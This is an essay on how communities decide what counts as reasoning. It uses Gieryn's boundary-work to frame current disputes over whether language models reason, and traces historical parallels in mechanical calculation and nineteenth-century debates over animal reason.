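# How communities decide what counts as machine reasoning

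## Boundary-work and the meanings of reasoning

People have argued for centuries about whether animals and machines can reason, often while agreeing about what the animal or machine did. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts the result but suspects that such models mostly retrieve and combine what they absorbed in training.

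The dispute is about language models, neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A language model can write intermediate text before its answer, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. In 2022 researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic when a prompt led them to write such text. "Reasoning model" is the industry's name for a language model with extra training to produce a long chain of thought before answering; OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems. Even if Bubeck and Kambhampati agreed on every benchmark score, they could still disagree about whether the models reason, because they differ over what a score would have to show.

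### Gieryn's account of boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied a similar quarrel over the word "science". Philosophers had long looked for the property that sets science apart. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. By the early 1980s, many scholars thought the search had failed. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) pointed out that people still draw the line every day. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Jobs, money and authority depend on these decisions, so the line is a practical problem for scientists. They respond with what Gieryn called boundary-work, attributing selected characteristics to their activity to separate it from rivals and gain authority, resources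 or independence.

His main example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who lectured on the progress of science at the Royal Institution in London when British researchers had few posts and poor facilities. Two groups stood in Tyndall's way, the clergy and engineers. The clergy still had so much authority over natural events that the government asked the Anglican church for national days of prayer against cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. Many Britons believed that engineers had built the steam engine and the telegraph without much help from scientists, which suggested there was little reason to pay for research.

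When arguing against the clergy, Tyndall described science as empirical and useful. He said that scientists check their theories against observed facts and that their discoveries improve the country's material condition, whereas religion belongs to poetry and emotion. During a controversy that began in 1872, he backed an experiment, never carried out, in which the whole nation would pray for the patients of one hospital so that someone could compare the death rates before and after.

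When Tyndall contrasted science with engineering, he described science as theoretical and pure. In an 1876 lecture in Glasgow he gave the example of brewers, who had learned from long experience which conditions produce good beer but not why, and so could not explain why a batch went sour. He had told the clergy that experience was the test of truth, but here he treated it as what brewers relied on because they lacked an explanation. He also argued that science did not need practical uses to justify it, and asked what the practical value of the *Iliad* was. Gieryn attributes this change of emphasis to the politics of funding. Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, argued that the industrialists who profited from research could pay for it, and Oxford and Cambridge were unlikely to expand their science teaching for the sake of making money.

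Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science is both empirical and theoretical, and that tension gave Tyndall two true descriptions, which he chose between depending on the rival he faced.

Gieryn argues that boundary-work is likely on three kinds of occasion. One is expansion, when a profession claims ground that others hold, as in Tyndall's campaign. Another is when a profession wants to protect its autonomy. In 1982, officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication because they feared it was helping the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that universities did basic research, which had contributed very little to the problem. The same panel reminded legislators that American technology depended on basic research.

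The remaining occasion for boundary-work is the exclusion of rivals who claim to belong. Gieryn's case is phrenology, the practice of reading character from the bumps on a skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, its leading advocate, George Combe, presented it as an empirical science that anyone could confirm by looking. The city's anatomists replied that only trained people could judge claims about the brain. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. When the philosopher William Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. In *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) re-examined the contest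 for that chair alongside later disputes, such as the one over cold fusion, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science.

### From "science" to "reasoning"

The idea of boundary-work extends from science to reasoning most easily where the word "reasoning" brings money or standing. Bubeck and Kambhampati even fight over the word "science" itself. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that he would put "scientific" in air quotes when speaking of certain papers critical of reasoning models. Kambhampati said of the habit of claiming abilities for models before anyone has shown them, "That's not science. That is investment." Bubeck's employer sells reasoning models. Kambhampati's background is in planning algorithms, an older branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions by explicit steps. Each has a stake in how people define "reasoning", though that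 does not make either of them wrong.

If Gieryn's account holds for reasoning, the properties people use to define it should vary with the rival they have in mind. A writer can point to language to separate humans from dogs, but needs another property, perhaps meaning or intention, to separate humans from a fluent chatbot. Whether people have actually changed their criteria in this way is a historical question, and the answer may differ between periods.

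Boundary-work fits disputes about reasoning less closely in some respects. The rivals in Gieryn's cases were people who could defend themselves and who lost careers, whereas animals and machines compete for nothing, and the interested parties are the trainers, companies, critics and disciplines that disagree about them. AI companies also want "reasoning" to cover more than it used to, which makes them more like Combe, who sought admission to science, than like the anatomists who kept him out. A more serious difference is that "science" names an institution, while "reasoning" names a capacity. An experiment can help settle whether a particular answer depended on particular steps, but there may be nothing further to discover about whether science is really pure or really applied.

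Gieryn's cases do not cover the confusion that arises when people share a word without noticing that they mean different things by it. Sociologists call a concept a "boundary object" if several communities can use it together while knowing that they interpret it differently. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on psychological vocabulary in AI governance, describes a "counterfeit" version, in which each community believes that the others interpret the word as it does. "Reasoning" can cause this confusion within a single sentence. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) first explains that in language processing the word means answering questions by complex generation with intermediate steps, then adds that current models are incapable of "genuine logical reasoning". The models therefore reason in the technical sense but not in the ordinary one, and a reader who missed the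 change in meaning could conclude either that they reason or that they don't.

### Three definitions and one problem

Most of the disputes depend on which of three definitions of reasoning people use, and a small problem shows how the definitions differ. A teacher needs 100 pencils, and the shop sells them only in packs of 12. Eight packs hold 96 pencils, so the teacher must buy nine.

On the **outcome definition**, a system reasons if it reliably gets right answers to problems that require inference. How it arrives at them does not matter. A single "nine" could be luck, so a tester would change the numbers and the story and count the successes. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers commonly evaluate reasoning in language models operationally, from behaviour. Bubeck leans the same way when he says that it is more productive to discuss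 what models can do. The difficulty is that a printed table listing the right number of packs for every order up to a thousand pencils never errs within its range, yet hardly anyone would say that it reasons. A defender can fairly reply that the range was too narrow and that no table could cover problems of every kind, but then the definition depends heavily on how wide a range "reliably" has to cover.

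Under the **process definition**, a system reasons only if it reaches its answers by the right kind of internal steps, so the table does not reason. In the pencil problem, those steps might be dividing, noticing the shortfall and adding a pack. A pupil who takes them but gets eight times twelve wrong has still reasoned, though badly. This definition is close to ordinary usage. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) sums up the usual definitions as thinking about something logically in order to make an inference. It is hard, however, to say which steps are the right kind. Most adults remember eight times twelve rather than working it out, and remembering is retrieval. Reasoning can also come in degrees under this definition. Kambhampati places language models somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, nearer to pattern matching. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM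 actually doing?* (2025) places them between traditional stochastic processes, which are governed by probability, and human-like abductive reasoning, which is inference to the best explanation.

It is tempting to treat the chain of thought as a record of the process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the reasoning of a language model as

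$$T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $C$ the context, $T$ the intermediate text and $A$ the answer. In words, the survey describes the intermediate steps as guiding the model from question to answer. The formula is weaker than that. It would hold just as well for a model that printed a faultless calculation about pencils and got its "nine" from somewhere else. Whether $A$ depends on $T$ is a matter for experiment.

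On the **understanding definition**, a system reasons only if it also grasps what its statements mean or why its conclusions follow. Suppose a pupil has learned to divide and round up, and correctly answers that a teacher who needs 100 pencils must buy nine packs of 12. The teacher then asks how many packs of 12 can be filled with 100 loose pencils. The division is the same, but the answer is eight, and a pupil who rounds up out of habit will get it wrong. A pupil who understood the first problem would know that the reason for rounding up was that the shop does not sell part of a pack, and would see that this reason does not apply to the second.

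The second question about pencils is itself scored by its answer, though, so it helps to distinguish a criterion from a test. The criterion is the property said to separate reasoning from what merely resembles it, and the test is whatever people use to detect that property. People can use the same test for different criteria, and someone who holds the understanding definition may deny that any number of right answers is enough. It also matters whose understanding is meant. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, require a mathematical proof to give humans understanding, which is a requirement about the proof's readers, not the machine.

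*Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless* (2025), a blog post, says that the label "reasoning" means only that a model generates more text before its final answer, and that the debate is meaningless without a clear definition. People in the debate do need to say what they mean by the word. But when people ask whether a model reasons, a large part of what they want to know is whether to trust its next answer, and they can't learn that from a stipulated label.

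### Interests and truth

The main objection to studying definitions in Gieryn's way is that an interest behind a claim does not make the claim false. The journal *Episteme* printed an exchange on this point that grew out of the "science wars", academic disputes over whether evidence or social forces explain what scientists believe. Sismondo (2005), in *Boundary Work and the Science Wars*, treated the philosopher James Robert Brown's book *Who Rules in Science?* as ideological work, produced by disciplinary interests and intended to maintain a discipline's authority to speak about knowledge. Brown (2005), in *Boundaries, Reasons, and Ideology*, replied that he had tried to give reasons why the sociologists were mistaken, and that Sismondo had responded by telling him he was really doing boundary work.

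Brown has a point. If every argument counts as boundary-work, then so does every reply, and the person accused can never get back to the subject. Sismondo's own discipline also has authority to maintain. The book had made a related complaint. According to a review, First Things' *Who Rules in Science?*, it said that social constructivists reject reasons as explanations of belief because reasons are not material and so cannot be causes. Brown thought that this put them in a difficult position. The difficulty is that a sociologist who publishes evidence for that view presumably hopes it will give readers a reason to change their minds.

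Phrenology shows how the two kinds of explanation fit together. The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations and a division of university labour to defend, and Gieryn is probably right that this affected how they described science. But bumps on the skull do not reveal character, and Hamilton's measurements were evidence against Combe whatever Hamilton stood to gain. An interest can explain why a person stresses one true thing and leaves out another, or why a standard changes in a particular year. It is therefore a good reason to check the argument rather than skip it. In *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, Havstad and Matthew Brown (a different Brown) likewise try to combine the sociologists' insights with the resources of philosophy.

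### How to judge a change of definition

In practice, checking the argument means asking three questions. One is whether anyone stated the new criterion before the machine or animal succeeded. Combe's description of phrenology as "estimative" looks like an escape because he gave it in answer to measurements that had gone against him. The AI effect, the claimed tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, raises a similar suspicion about critics of AI. Timing is not conclusive, however, because people sometimes learn that a test was too easy by watching something pass it that plainly should not have, as with the table of pencil packs. A late criterion may be correct, but its supporters need to give more of an argument for it.

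That argument needs a reason for dropping the old criterion other than the wish to keep the newcomer out or let it in. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives one in the Quanta Magazine essay. She says people want a right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system, including in fields where nobody can easily verify the result. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, argues similarly about a large batch of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The company had not said how often the system failed, or whether it wrote each proof in one attempt or went through repeated rounds with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Without such facts, Marcus wrote, nobody could tell how far the method would generalise outside mathematics. These reasons are good partly because evidence could show them to be wrong. They imply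 that a system with the wrong process will fail somewhere, so if it keeps succeeding with unfamiliar problems in field after field, a critic who relied on them will have to give them up or find others.

Another question is whether people apply the new criterion equally to humans. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts intuitive human judgements driven by biases and rules of thumb as informal reasoning. A critic who accepts only explicit rule-following as reasoning in machines would have to exclude much of this if the same standard applied to humans. Bubeck appeals to equal treatment when he remarks that humans do not use Lean when they reason. But equal treatment is just as awkward for the companies. Anyone who calls a long chain of thought reasoning, whatever part it played in the answer, would have to say the same of the working a pupil wrote after copying the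 answer from a neighbour.

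## Mechanical calculation and the definition of intelligence, 1637–1870

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), long before anyone built a reliable calculating machine, the philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked like human beings and copied their actions as closely as possible. He thought two tests would distinguish them from people.

One test was language. A machine might utter words in response to touch, asking what people wanted when touched in one place and crying out in pain when touched in another. But it could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The other test was range. A machine might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from knowledge.

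Descartes argued that a mechanical part needs a particular arrangement for each particular action, while reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. Life presents more situations than a machine could have parts for, so he called a machine that could cope with all of them "morally impossible", meaning impossible in practice. Conversation raises the same difficulty, because there is no end to the remarks that might need a reply.

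Both tests look only at behaviour, but their underlying criterion, acting from knowledge, belongs to the process and understanding definitions. Descartes's argument is strong against a machine that works like the printed table of pencil packs, with a separate entry for every case, but he wrongly assumed that every machine must work that way. In the 1640s Blaise Pascal tried to sell an arithmetic machine whose wheels could add any numbers that fitted on its dials, with no separate part for each sum. Pascal's machine could only do arithmetic, though, so it would have failed both tests.

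Descartes applied the tests to animals too. Parrots can utter words but do not show that they understand them, whereas people born deaf and mute invent their own signs. (The philologist Max Müller later defended language as the boundary between humans and animals in the dispute over Darwin.) Descartes dismissed the fact that some animals outdo us at particular tasks, since a clock also measures time better than we can. He had a religious stake in the question. Apart from denying God, he wrote, no error did more to lead weak minds away from virtue than believing that animals have souls like ours, because people would then expect no more after death than awaits flies and ants. But he stated his tests before any machine came close to passing them, and a machine that passed would have refuted him.

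### How calculation came to be called mechanical

The example of the clock implies that a task may require no reason even if a machine does it superbly. People later came to think of calculation this way. The historian Lorraine Daston argues in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017) that calculation sank from an intellectual to a mechanical activity between about 1800 and 1970, even though people still did much of it. Earlier writers had told stories about the mental arithmetic of Euler, Gauss and Ampère, which they took as an early sign of mathematical genius.

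Daston's central case is a French project of the 1790s. The revolutionary government had adopted decimal measures, including a decimal division of the quarter circle, which required new trigonometric tables. The job fell to Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who directed the national land survey, the Cadastre. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* (1824), he recalled that he could not have lived long enough to finish by the older methods. Then, in a bookshop, he opened Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* to the chapter on the division of labour, which describes a workshop where each worker performs one step in making a pin. Prony decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

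He divided his staff into three sections. Four or five distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight calculators with a knowledge of higher mathematics turned the formulas into starting values, which they wrote on the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty computers, a word that meant people until the mid-twentieth century, filled in the other 99 lines. They needed only to add, subtract and write legibly, and each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. The calculators then checked the finished sheets.

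Addition is enough because of the method of differences, which Charles Babbage explained using square numbers in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). The first differences are the gaps between successive squares, and the second differences are the gaps between the first differences.

| Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 |
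| 16 | 9 | 2 |

A computer who has the last row adds 9 to 16 and gets 25, the next square. Adding 2 to 9 gives 11, the next first difference, and 25 plus 11 is 36. In general,

$$f(n+1) = f(n) + \Delta f(n), \qquad \Delta f(n+1) = \Delta f(n) + \Delta^2 f(n)$$

where $\Delta f$ is the first difference and $\Delta^2 f$ the second. The computer never multiplies and need not know what a square is. With logarithms the differences never become exactly constant, but after several rounds of subtraction they change so little that a computer can treat them as constant for a short stretch, until the calculators supply fresh starting values. By Prony's estimate, formulas supplied at most one per cent of some 2.3 million numbers, and addition and subtraction supplied the rest.

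Prony called the human computers' operations "purely mechanical", meaning that they could do the work without knowing what it was for. Daston points out that they used nothing more complicated than a quill pen. Prony also said that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with the most limited intelligence, whose existence he described as almost automatic.

Babbage, a mathematician and political economist, expected a finished calculating engine to replace the whole section of human computers. He reported that nine-tenths of them knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they were usually more accurate than those who knew more. He wrote that their work "may almost be termed mechanical". As Daston reconstructs the inference, if mindless workers could be so reliable, mindless machines might be too.

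That inference is weak by itself, because a person who adds without thinking about logarithms still has to read the figures and remember to carry. Babbage had a better argument. He asked readers to picture three clocks, A, B and C, whose hands point to 1, 3 and 2. Pulling a clock's string makes it strike the number its hand points to. Each stroke of B moves A's hand forward one division, and each stroke of C moves B's. If someone keeps pulling the strings in the order A, B, C, clock A strikes the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on. This would show that a machine could do the computers' work regardless of how much mathematics they knew.

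People can conclude from a calculating machine either that machines have some intelligence or that calculation requires none. According to Daston, they drew the second conclusion, and the machines made human calculators look more mechanical. But people may still think when they do a task that can be done without thought. A child who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form fifty pairs, each adding up to 101, has plainly reasoned, even though an adding machine would get the same total.

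### Where the mental work went

Daston also denies that the machines removed the mental labour. When the British Nautical Almanac, which publishes astronomical tables for navigators, brought in calculating machines around 1930, the effort moved to other people. Before then, the superintendent could tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished copy four or five months later. With the machines, the same job took six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing work for the machines took 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The operators also had to concentrate. A 1931 study of French railway clerks counted sixteen steps in each machine calculation and found that nobody could sustain the necessary attention for long without rest.

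For this reason Daston thinks that the most important people in Prony's scheme were the seven or eight calculators in the middle, who broke hard mathematics into steps that others could follow. She sees their work as a forerunner of computer programming. Babbage's engine would not have replaced them. He expected it to give mathematicians the new task of finding better ways to turn formulas into numbers for the machine.

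### Machines, divided labour or low status

Calculating machines came too late to have started the decline in calculation's status. Prony's human computers worked in the 1790s, but the first calculating machine to sell successfully, the Thomas Arithmometer of 1820, was not in wide use until the 1870s. Machines probably did help to complete the change. By the end of the century, treatises on calculating machines insisted that great calculators were seldom great mathematicians. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested a calculating prodigy against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris, and the best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying small numbers.

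The division of labour may better explain why calculation lost standing. In the late eighteenth century, the Nautical Almanac's computers followed written rules and filled in printed forms, but each was responsible for a whole month of tides or positions of the moon. Daston does not count their work as mechanical in either sense. Computing could also lead to a distinguished career. Edwin Dunkin became a computer at the Royal Observatory at seventeen and was later president of the Royal Astronomical Society. These cases suggest that dividing the work more finely lowered its standing, but posts with prospects may also have attracted people whom employers already respected.

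The status of the workers is hard to separate from the division of labour, since employers divide work partly to hire cheaper people. "Mechanical" was also an insult long before Prony. In *Historicizing the Self-Evident*, an interview with Jack Gross (2020), Daston said that the word had acquired derogatory associations by the Middle Ages, when scholars contrasted the mechanical arts, such as farming and cooking, with the liberal arts. But arithmetic was a liberal art, so the insult must have come to apply to it for another reason, possibly a dislike of rote learning. Condorcet, who wrote textbooks for the schools of the French Revolution, advised against memorising the multiplication tables because that would be merely mechanical, and he was thinking of future citizens, not poorly paid clerks.

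Prony's archives do not match his account. Denis Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, studied the salary lists and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 computers, although Prony claimed sixty to eighty in 1801 and as many as 200 in 1832. A list from autumn 1794 puts five of the probable computers in the same pay class as the mathematician Charles Haros. Roegel also doubts the bookshop story. Prony's notice of 1801 does not mention Smith, and his later telling has him teaching at the École Polytechnique, which did not yet exist at the time. Nearly all the computers did the same task, so they were not specialised like Smith's pin-makers.

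Prony claimed, without giving figures, that the least intelligent computers made the fewest mistakes. The history of his tables is a reason to doubt this. In *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, the management scholar Jean-Louis Peaucelle (2012) found that sixteen of the people who recalculated the tables were geographers, whom the survey had recruited through a national competition to map Paris. The recalculation was necessary because the first version, which took nine months, had so many errors. Redoing and checking it took two and a half years with about twice as many people.

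Some of the people who did the "purely mechanical" work were educated and fairly well paid. This makes it less likely that calculation lost its standing because the workers had none. A better explanation is that other people had already done the thinking. The workers' reputation may still have mattered, because Babbage and his readers knew them only through Prony's description. Prony and Babbage also had an interest in making the work sound simple, since Prony still hoped to have his tables printed and Babbage had an engine to finish. The evidence rules out machines as the original cause and favours the division of labour, but it cannot show how much the workers' supposed stupidity contributed.

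### Lovelace and Jevons

Babbage then designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose machine that he never completed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of an account of it by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, with her own notes. She wrote that the engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do but had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could follow mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths. According to the preface to *Calculating Engines* (1889), which reprints the publication, Babbage thought it proved that machinery could now carry out all the operations of analysis. He and Lovelace could both be right, since a machine could carry out every operation without being able to decide which ones are worth carrying out.

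Lovelace's criterion, origination, could mean two things. If it means producing something that surprises people, Babbage had already shown that a machine could do it. Seth Bullock, in *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*, describes how Babbage demonstrated part of an earlier machine, the Difference Engine, to guests at his house. It produced numbers by one rule for so long that they expected the rule to continue, and then it switched to another. This astonished the guests, but Babbage had set the change in advance. Alan Turing's later reply to Lovelace also appeals to surprise. If origination means producing a result that can't be traced to anyone's instructions, the engine fails, but a well-taught mathematician might fail too.

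Menabrea thought the engine could calculate but not reason, unless someone turned the rules of reasoning into algebra. George Boole soon did so, and the economist William Stanley Jevons used his own version of Boole's logic to build a keyboard machine known as the logical piano. In an 1870 paper that Bullock quotes, Jevons wrote that the machine could replace most of "the action of thought required in the performance of logical deduction".

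Jevons's piano worked by elimination. Take the terms "iron", "metal" and "element". A thing may or may not be each of these, which gives eight combinations. The premise that all iron is metal rules out the two combinations in which something is iron but not metal. The premise that all metals are elements rules out the two in which something is metal but not an element. In every remaining combination that includes iron, the thing is also an element, so all iron is an element. The piano held the sixteen combinations of four terms. The operator entered the premises on the keys, and only the combinations consistent with them stayed on display.

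A machine that drew conclusions from premises was a harder case than arithmetic for anyone who wanted to keep reasoning for humans, because drawing such conclusions was the standard example of reasoning. The logician John Venn argued in 1880 that logical work has four steps: stating the facts in accurate logical language, putting the statements into a form that an engine can use, combining them, and interpreting the result. Venn thought that an engine could help only with the combining. As Bullock notes, this resembles Prony's scheme, with the machine in place of the human computers.

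Venn was right about what the piano's operator had to do, though it is suspicious that he drew the line between reasoning and mechanical work only after the piano already worked. Jevons accepted a similar limit. His logic worked by substituting like terms, such as "London" and "the capital of England", and he could not mechanise the judgement of which terms were alike. But Venn's answer also excludes the work of a student who is given premises in symbols and asked only for the conclusion. The student only combines the premises, and logicians had long called that reasoning.

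## The dispute over animal reason, 1871–1913

While logicians argued over whether Jevons's machine reasoned, naturalists argued over whether dogs and other animals did. Critics of evolution had objected that even if the human body descended from other animals, the human mind was too different from theirs to have done so. In 1871 Charles Darwin replied that the mental faculties of humans and the higher mammals differed only in degree, and he counted reason among those they shared.

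Darwin's evidence was mostly stories. One retriever could not carry two wounded ducks across a stream together, so she killed one, took the other over and came back for the dead bird, although she had never harmed game before. Two thirsty dogs crossing a dry plain in Texas ran down into thirty or forty hollows, as if they knew that low ground was the likeliest place for water. Darwin granted that no dog would form a general proposition about where water collects, and he doubted that the people he called savages would either. But both would search the same hollows, and he called this an act of reason in both cases.

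The claim that animals reason was older than the theory of evolution. *Three Pioneers of Comparative Psychology in America, 1843-1890* (Johnston, 2003) describes how Lewis Henry Morgan, an American lawyer who was not an evolutionist, defended it in 1843. Morgan pointed out that a beaver choosing a site for a dam has to take account of the width of the stream, the height of the banks and the supply of trees. People would credit a man who did this with abstract thought, so Morgan saw no good reason to call it instinct in a beaver. His demand for equal treatment was fair, but his evidence was weak, with some examples taken from Pliny and Aesop's *Fables*.

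### Romanes's anecdotes

Darwin's protégé George Romanes tried to make the study of animal reason scientific. His *Animal Intelligence* (1882) surveyed species from amoebas to great apes, mostly through reports he had received from correspondents or found in print. Romanes defined reason as the intentional fitting of means to ends, with conscious knowledge of how the two are related. According to Fitzpatrick and Goodrich's *Building a science of animal minds*, he counted any case of an individual animal learning from experience as an example of reason.

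One report described an orangutan that wanted a key but had a rope too short to reach it. The animal untied three knots in the rope, and the witness added that the orangutan had recognised the obstacle. Critics pointed out that the witness had seen the untying but only inferred the recognition, and that another witness might have inferred something else.

Romanes was more careful than his reputation suggests. A Mrs Hutton told him that she had seen ants bury their dead, and that they had killed other ants for shirking the digging. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) uses this story as an example of how later psychologists misread him. Romanes used her account only to confirm that ants bury other ants, added a clergyman's report of the same thing, and suggested that burial was an instinct that kept the nest healthy. But he usually printed his correspondents' accounts word for word without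 rejecting their interpretations, so readers could easily think he accepted them.

### Müller's barrier

The Oxford philologist Friedrich Max Müller thought that no collection of anecdotes could show that animals reason. He held that thought and words cannot exist without each other, and that only humans have either. He defined reason as the handling of abstract concepts. Since he believed that even the earliest roots of language expressed concepts, he concluded that they could not have developed gradually from animal cries.

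Descartes had used language as a test for reason, but Müller made it a requirement for reasoning. By his definition, an animal without speech cannot reason, however cleverly it behaves. Darwin remarked that this required a strange definition of "thought". He also argued that infants of ten or eleven months could not connect sounds with general ideas as quickly as they do unless they already had the ideas. Müller had a professional stake in the dispute, because if he was right, philologists could settle a question about human origins that Darwin had claimed for zoology. Darwin's point about infants was a serious objection because people could investigate whether children acquire words or ideas first.

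### Intelligence and reason

Conwy Lloyd Morgan (1852–1936), a different Morgan, taught geology and zoology at Bristol. He accepted both evolution and much of what Müller said about language. His teacher, Thomas Henry Huxley, had shown him how to combine them. Huxley thought that a very slight change in the brain could have made language possible, and that language then enormously increased mental power.

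Romanes had claimed that the idea "good for eating" passes through a dog's mind when it sniffs a biscuit. Morgan answered that the sight of the biscuit makes the dog expect a certain smell and taste, and that this expectation is enough to make it eat. In his view, a dog cannot think about edibility apart from any particular thing to eat, but people can because they have a word for it.

Morgan explained learning in the same way. A dog that swims across a river may learn to enter the water farther upstream to allow for the current. Romanes would say that the dog understood how the current affects a swimmer. Morgan thought it might simply have learned that one starting point leads to mud and another to a good landing place. He called this learning from experience "intelligence" and kept "reason" for the ability to think about relations themselves. By 1894 he was writing that only a being "able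 to focus the *therefore*" is rational, which is a version of the understanding definition.

The quarrel was therefore partly about the word "reason", since both men agreed that dogs learn. But they also disagreed about what the dog understood. A dog that understood currents should choose a good starting point at an unfamiliar river, while a dog that had only learned about two places on one bank should not. Anecdotes could rarely settle this, because the person telling the story seldom knew what the animal had done before.

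### Morgan's canon and Garner's phonograph

In August 1892, at a congress of experimental psychology in London, Morgan proposed the rule that psychologists now call Morgan's canon. He said that nobody should credit an animal's activity to "a higher psychical faculty" if one "which stands lower in the psychological scale" can fairly explain it. In practice this usually meant explaining an animal's actions by learned associations between stimuli, responses and rewards rather than by reason.

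Radick (2000), in *Morgan's canon, Garner's phonograph, and the evolutionary origins of language and reason*, argues that Morgan's rule depended on Müller's doctrine that reason requires language, although it looks like ordinary scientific caution. Morgan had corresponded with Müller since the 1880s and cited him on abstraction. If the doctrine is right and animals have no language, anyone who explains a dog's behaviour by reason is probably wrong. On this account, Morgan wanted the rule because he already doubted that animals reasoned.

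Evidence of animal language could therefore undermine the rule, and the American naturalist Richard Lynch Garner was trying to collect it. Garner, a former schoolteacher with little scientific training, agreed with Müller that speech and reason go together, but he thought that monkeys had both. In 1891 he began to record monkeys with Edison's phonograph, play the recordings to other monkeys and watch their reactions. He claimed to have translated the Capuchin words for food, drink and alarm. When a shipment of rhesus monkeys reached New York's Central Park, he had them kept apart from the monkeys already there and played them a recording of the residents' greeting. The newcomers' excitement convinced him that they knew the word, but monkeys might get excited at hearing any unseen monkey.

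Garner next planned to sit in a metal cage in the Congo forest and record gorillas and chimpanzees. Morgan knew about this plan when he reviewed Garner's book in September 1892. He compared the monkeys' "words" with the five sounds he had heard from chicks in their first week, and judged that they expressed feelings and cravings. He also wrote that Garner needed training in psychology before he had the right to a scientific opinion on whether animals reason. The Edinburgh anatomists had said much the same to the phrenologists. But Morgan praised Garner for experimenting and wished him success.

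In August 1893, with Garner due home within months, Morgan wrote that he saw no evidence that animals could perceive relationships, which reason requires. He called this "merely an opinion" and said he would not be ashamed to change it before the end of the year. He added that the distinction between intelligence and reason would stand even if someone proved animals rational. Radick links the odd deadline to Garner's return. This would explain it, but Morgan did not mention Garner there, so the explanation rests on the timing and on what Morgan's review had shown he knew.

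The following year Morgan defended the canon in a textbook without mentioning language. He now described three ways evolution might have produced animal minds. A dog might have a human mind without the higher faculties, or all the human faculties in a weaker form. Or evolution might have added some faculties and altered the proportions of others to suit each species' way of life, in which case a dog's mind might be very unlike a human one. Morgan preferred the third view, and he thought it obliged psychologists not to assume that an animal had a higher faculty without good evidence.

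The textbook also made reason harder to attain. In 1893 Morgan had called the perception of relationships essential to reason. In 1894 he attributed that perception, along with the ability to describe things, to extinct ancestors of humans, and reserved reason for a higher level of beings who can explain. Even if Garner had come back with recordings of apes describing things, they would no longer have counted as evidence of reason. It seems fair to call the change a precaution, since Morgan knew such recordings might be coming. He had not yet heard any, so unlike Combe he was not explaining away a result.

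Garner never made the recordings. The company that controlled phonographs in Britain would not let him take one to the Congo. After his return, Henry Labouchère, the politician who edited the weekly *Truth*, accused him of spending his time at a Catholic mission drinking the Fathers' claret. Psychologists stopped paying attention to him, although the scandal had no bearing on whether apes have language. In 1980, researchers published a study of vervet monkeys' alarm calls that used playback in much the same way. One of them told Radick she had never heard of Garner.

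### Building a profession

Arnet emphasises Morgan's efforts to build a discipline. *Nature* was printing casual observations of animals every week, and psychologists were still fighting to have their field recognised as a science. A rule of interpretation let trained psychologists distinguish their work from pet owners' stories. Morgan called for university chairs and laboratories in animal psychology, and he insisted that people who discussed animal minds first learn to observe their own systematically. This requirement was reasonable, because someone who knows several ways of arriving at the same action is less likely to settle on the first explanation, but it would also have excluded most of Romanes's correspondents.

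Fitzpatrick and Goodrich treat Morgan's philosophy of science as central. In the 1880s he held that science depends on verification. People can check a psychologist's conclusions against their own experience and report what they find, but a dog cannot. He compared the study of animal minds to doing astronomy with mirrors of unknown curvature, and advised researchers to study only what animals do. Romanes answered that this argument would make human psychology impossible too. By 1890 Morgan had come to accept theories that fitted well with everything else people knew, which allowed claims about animal minds.

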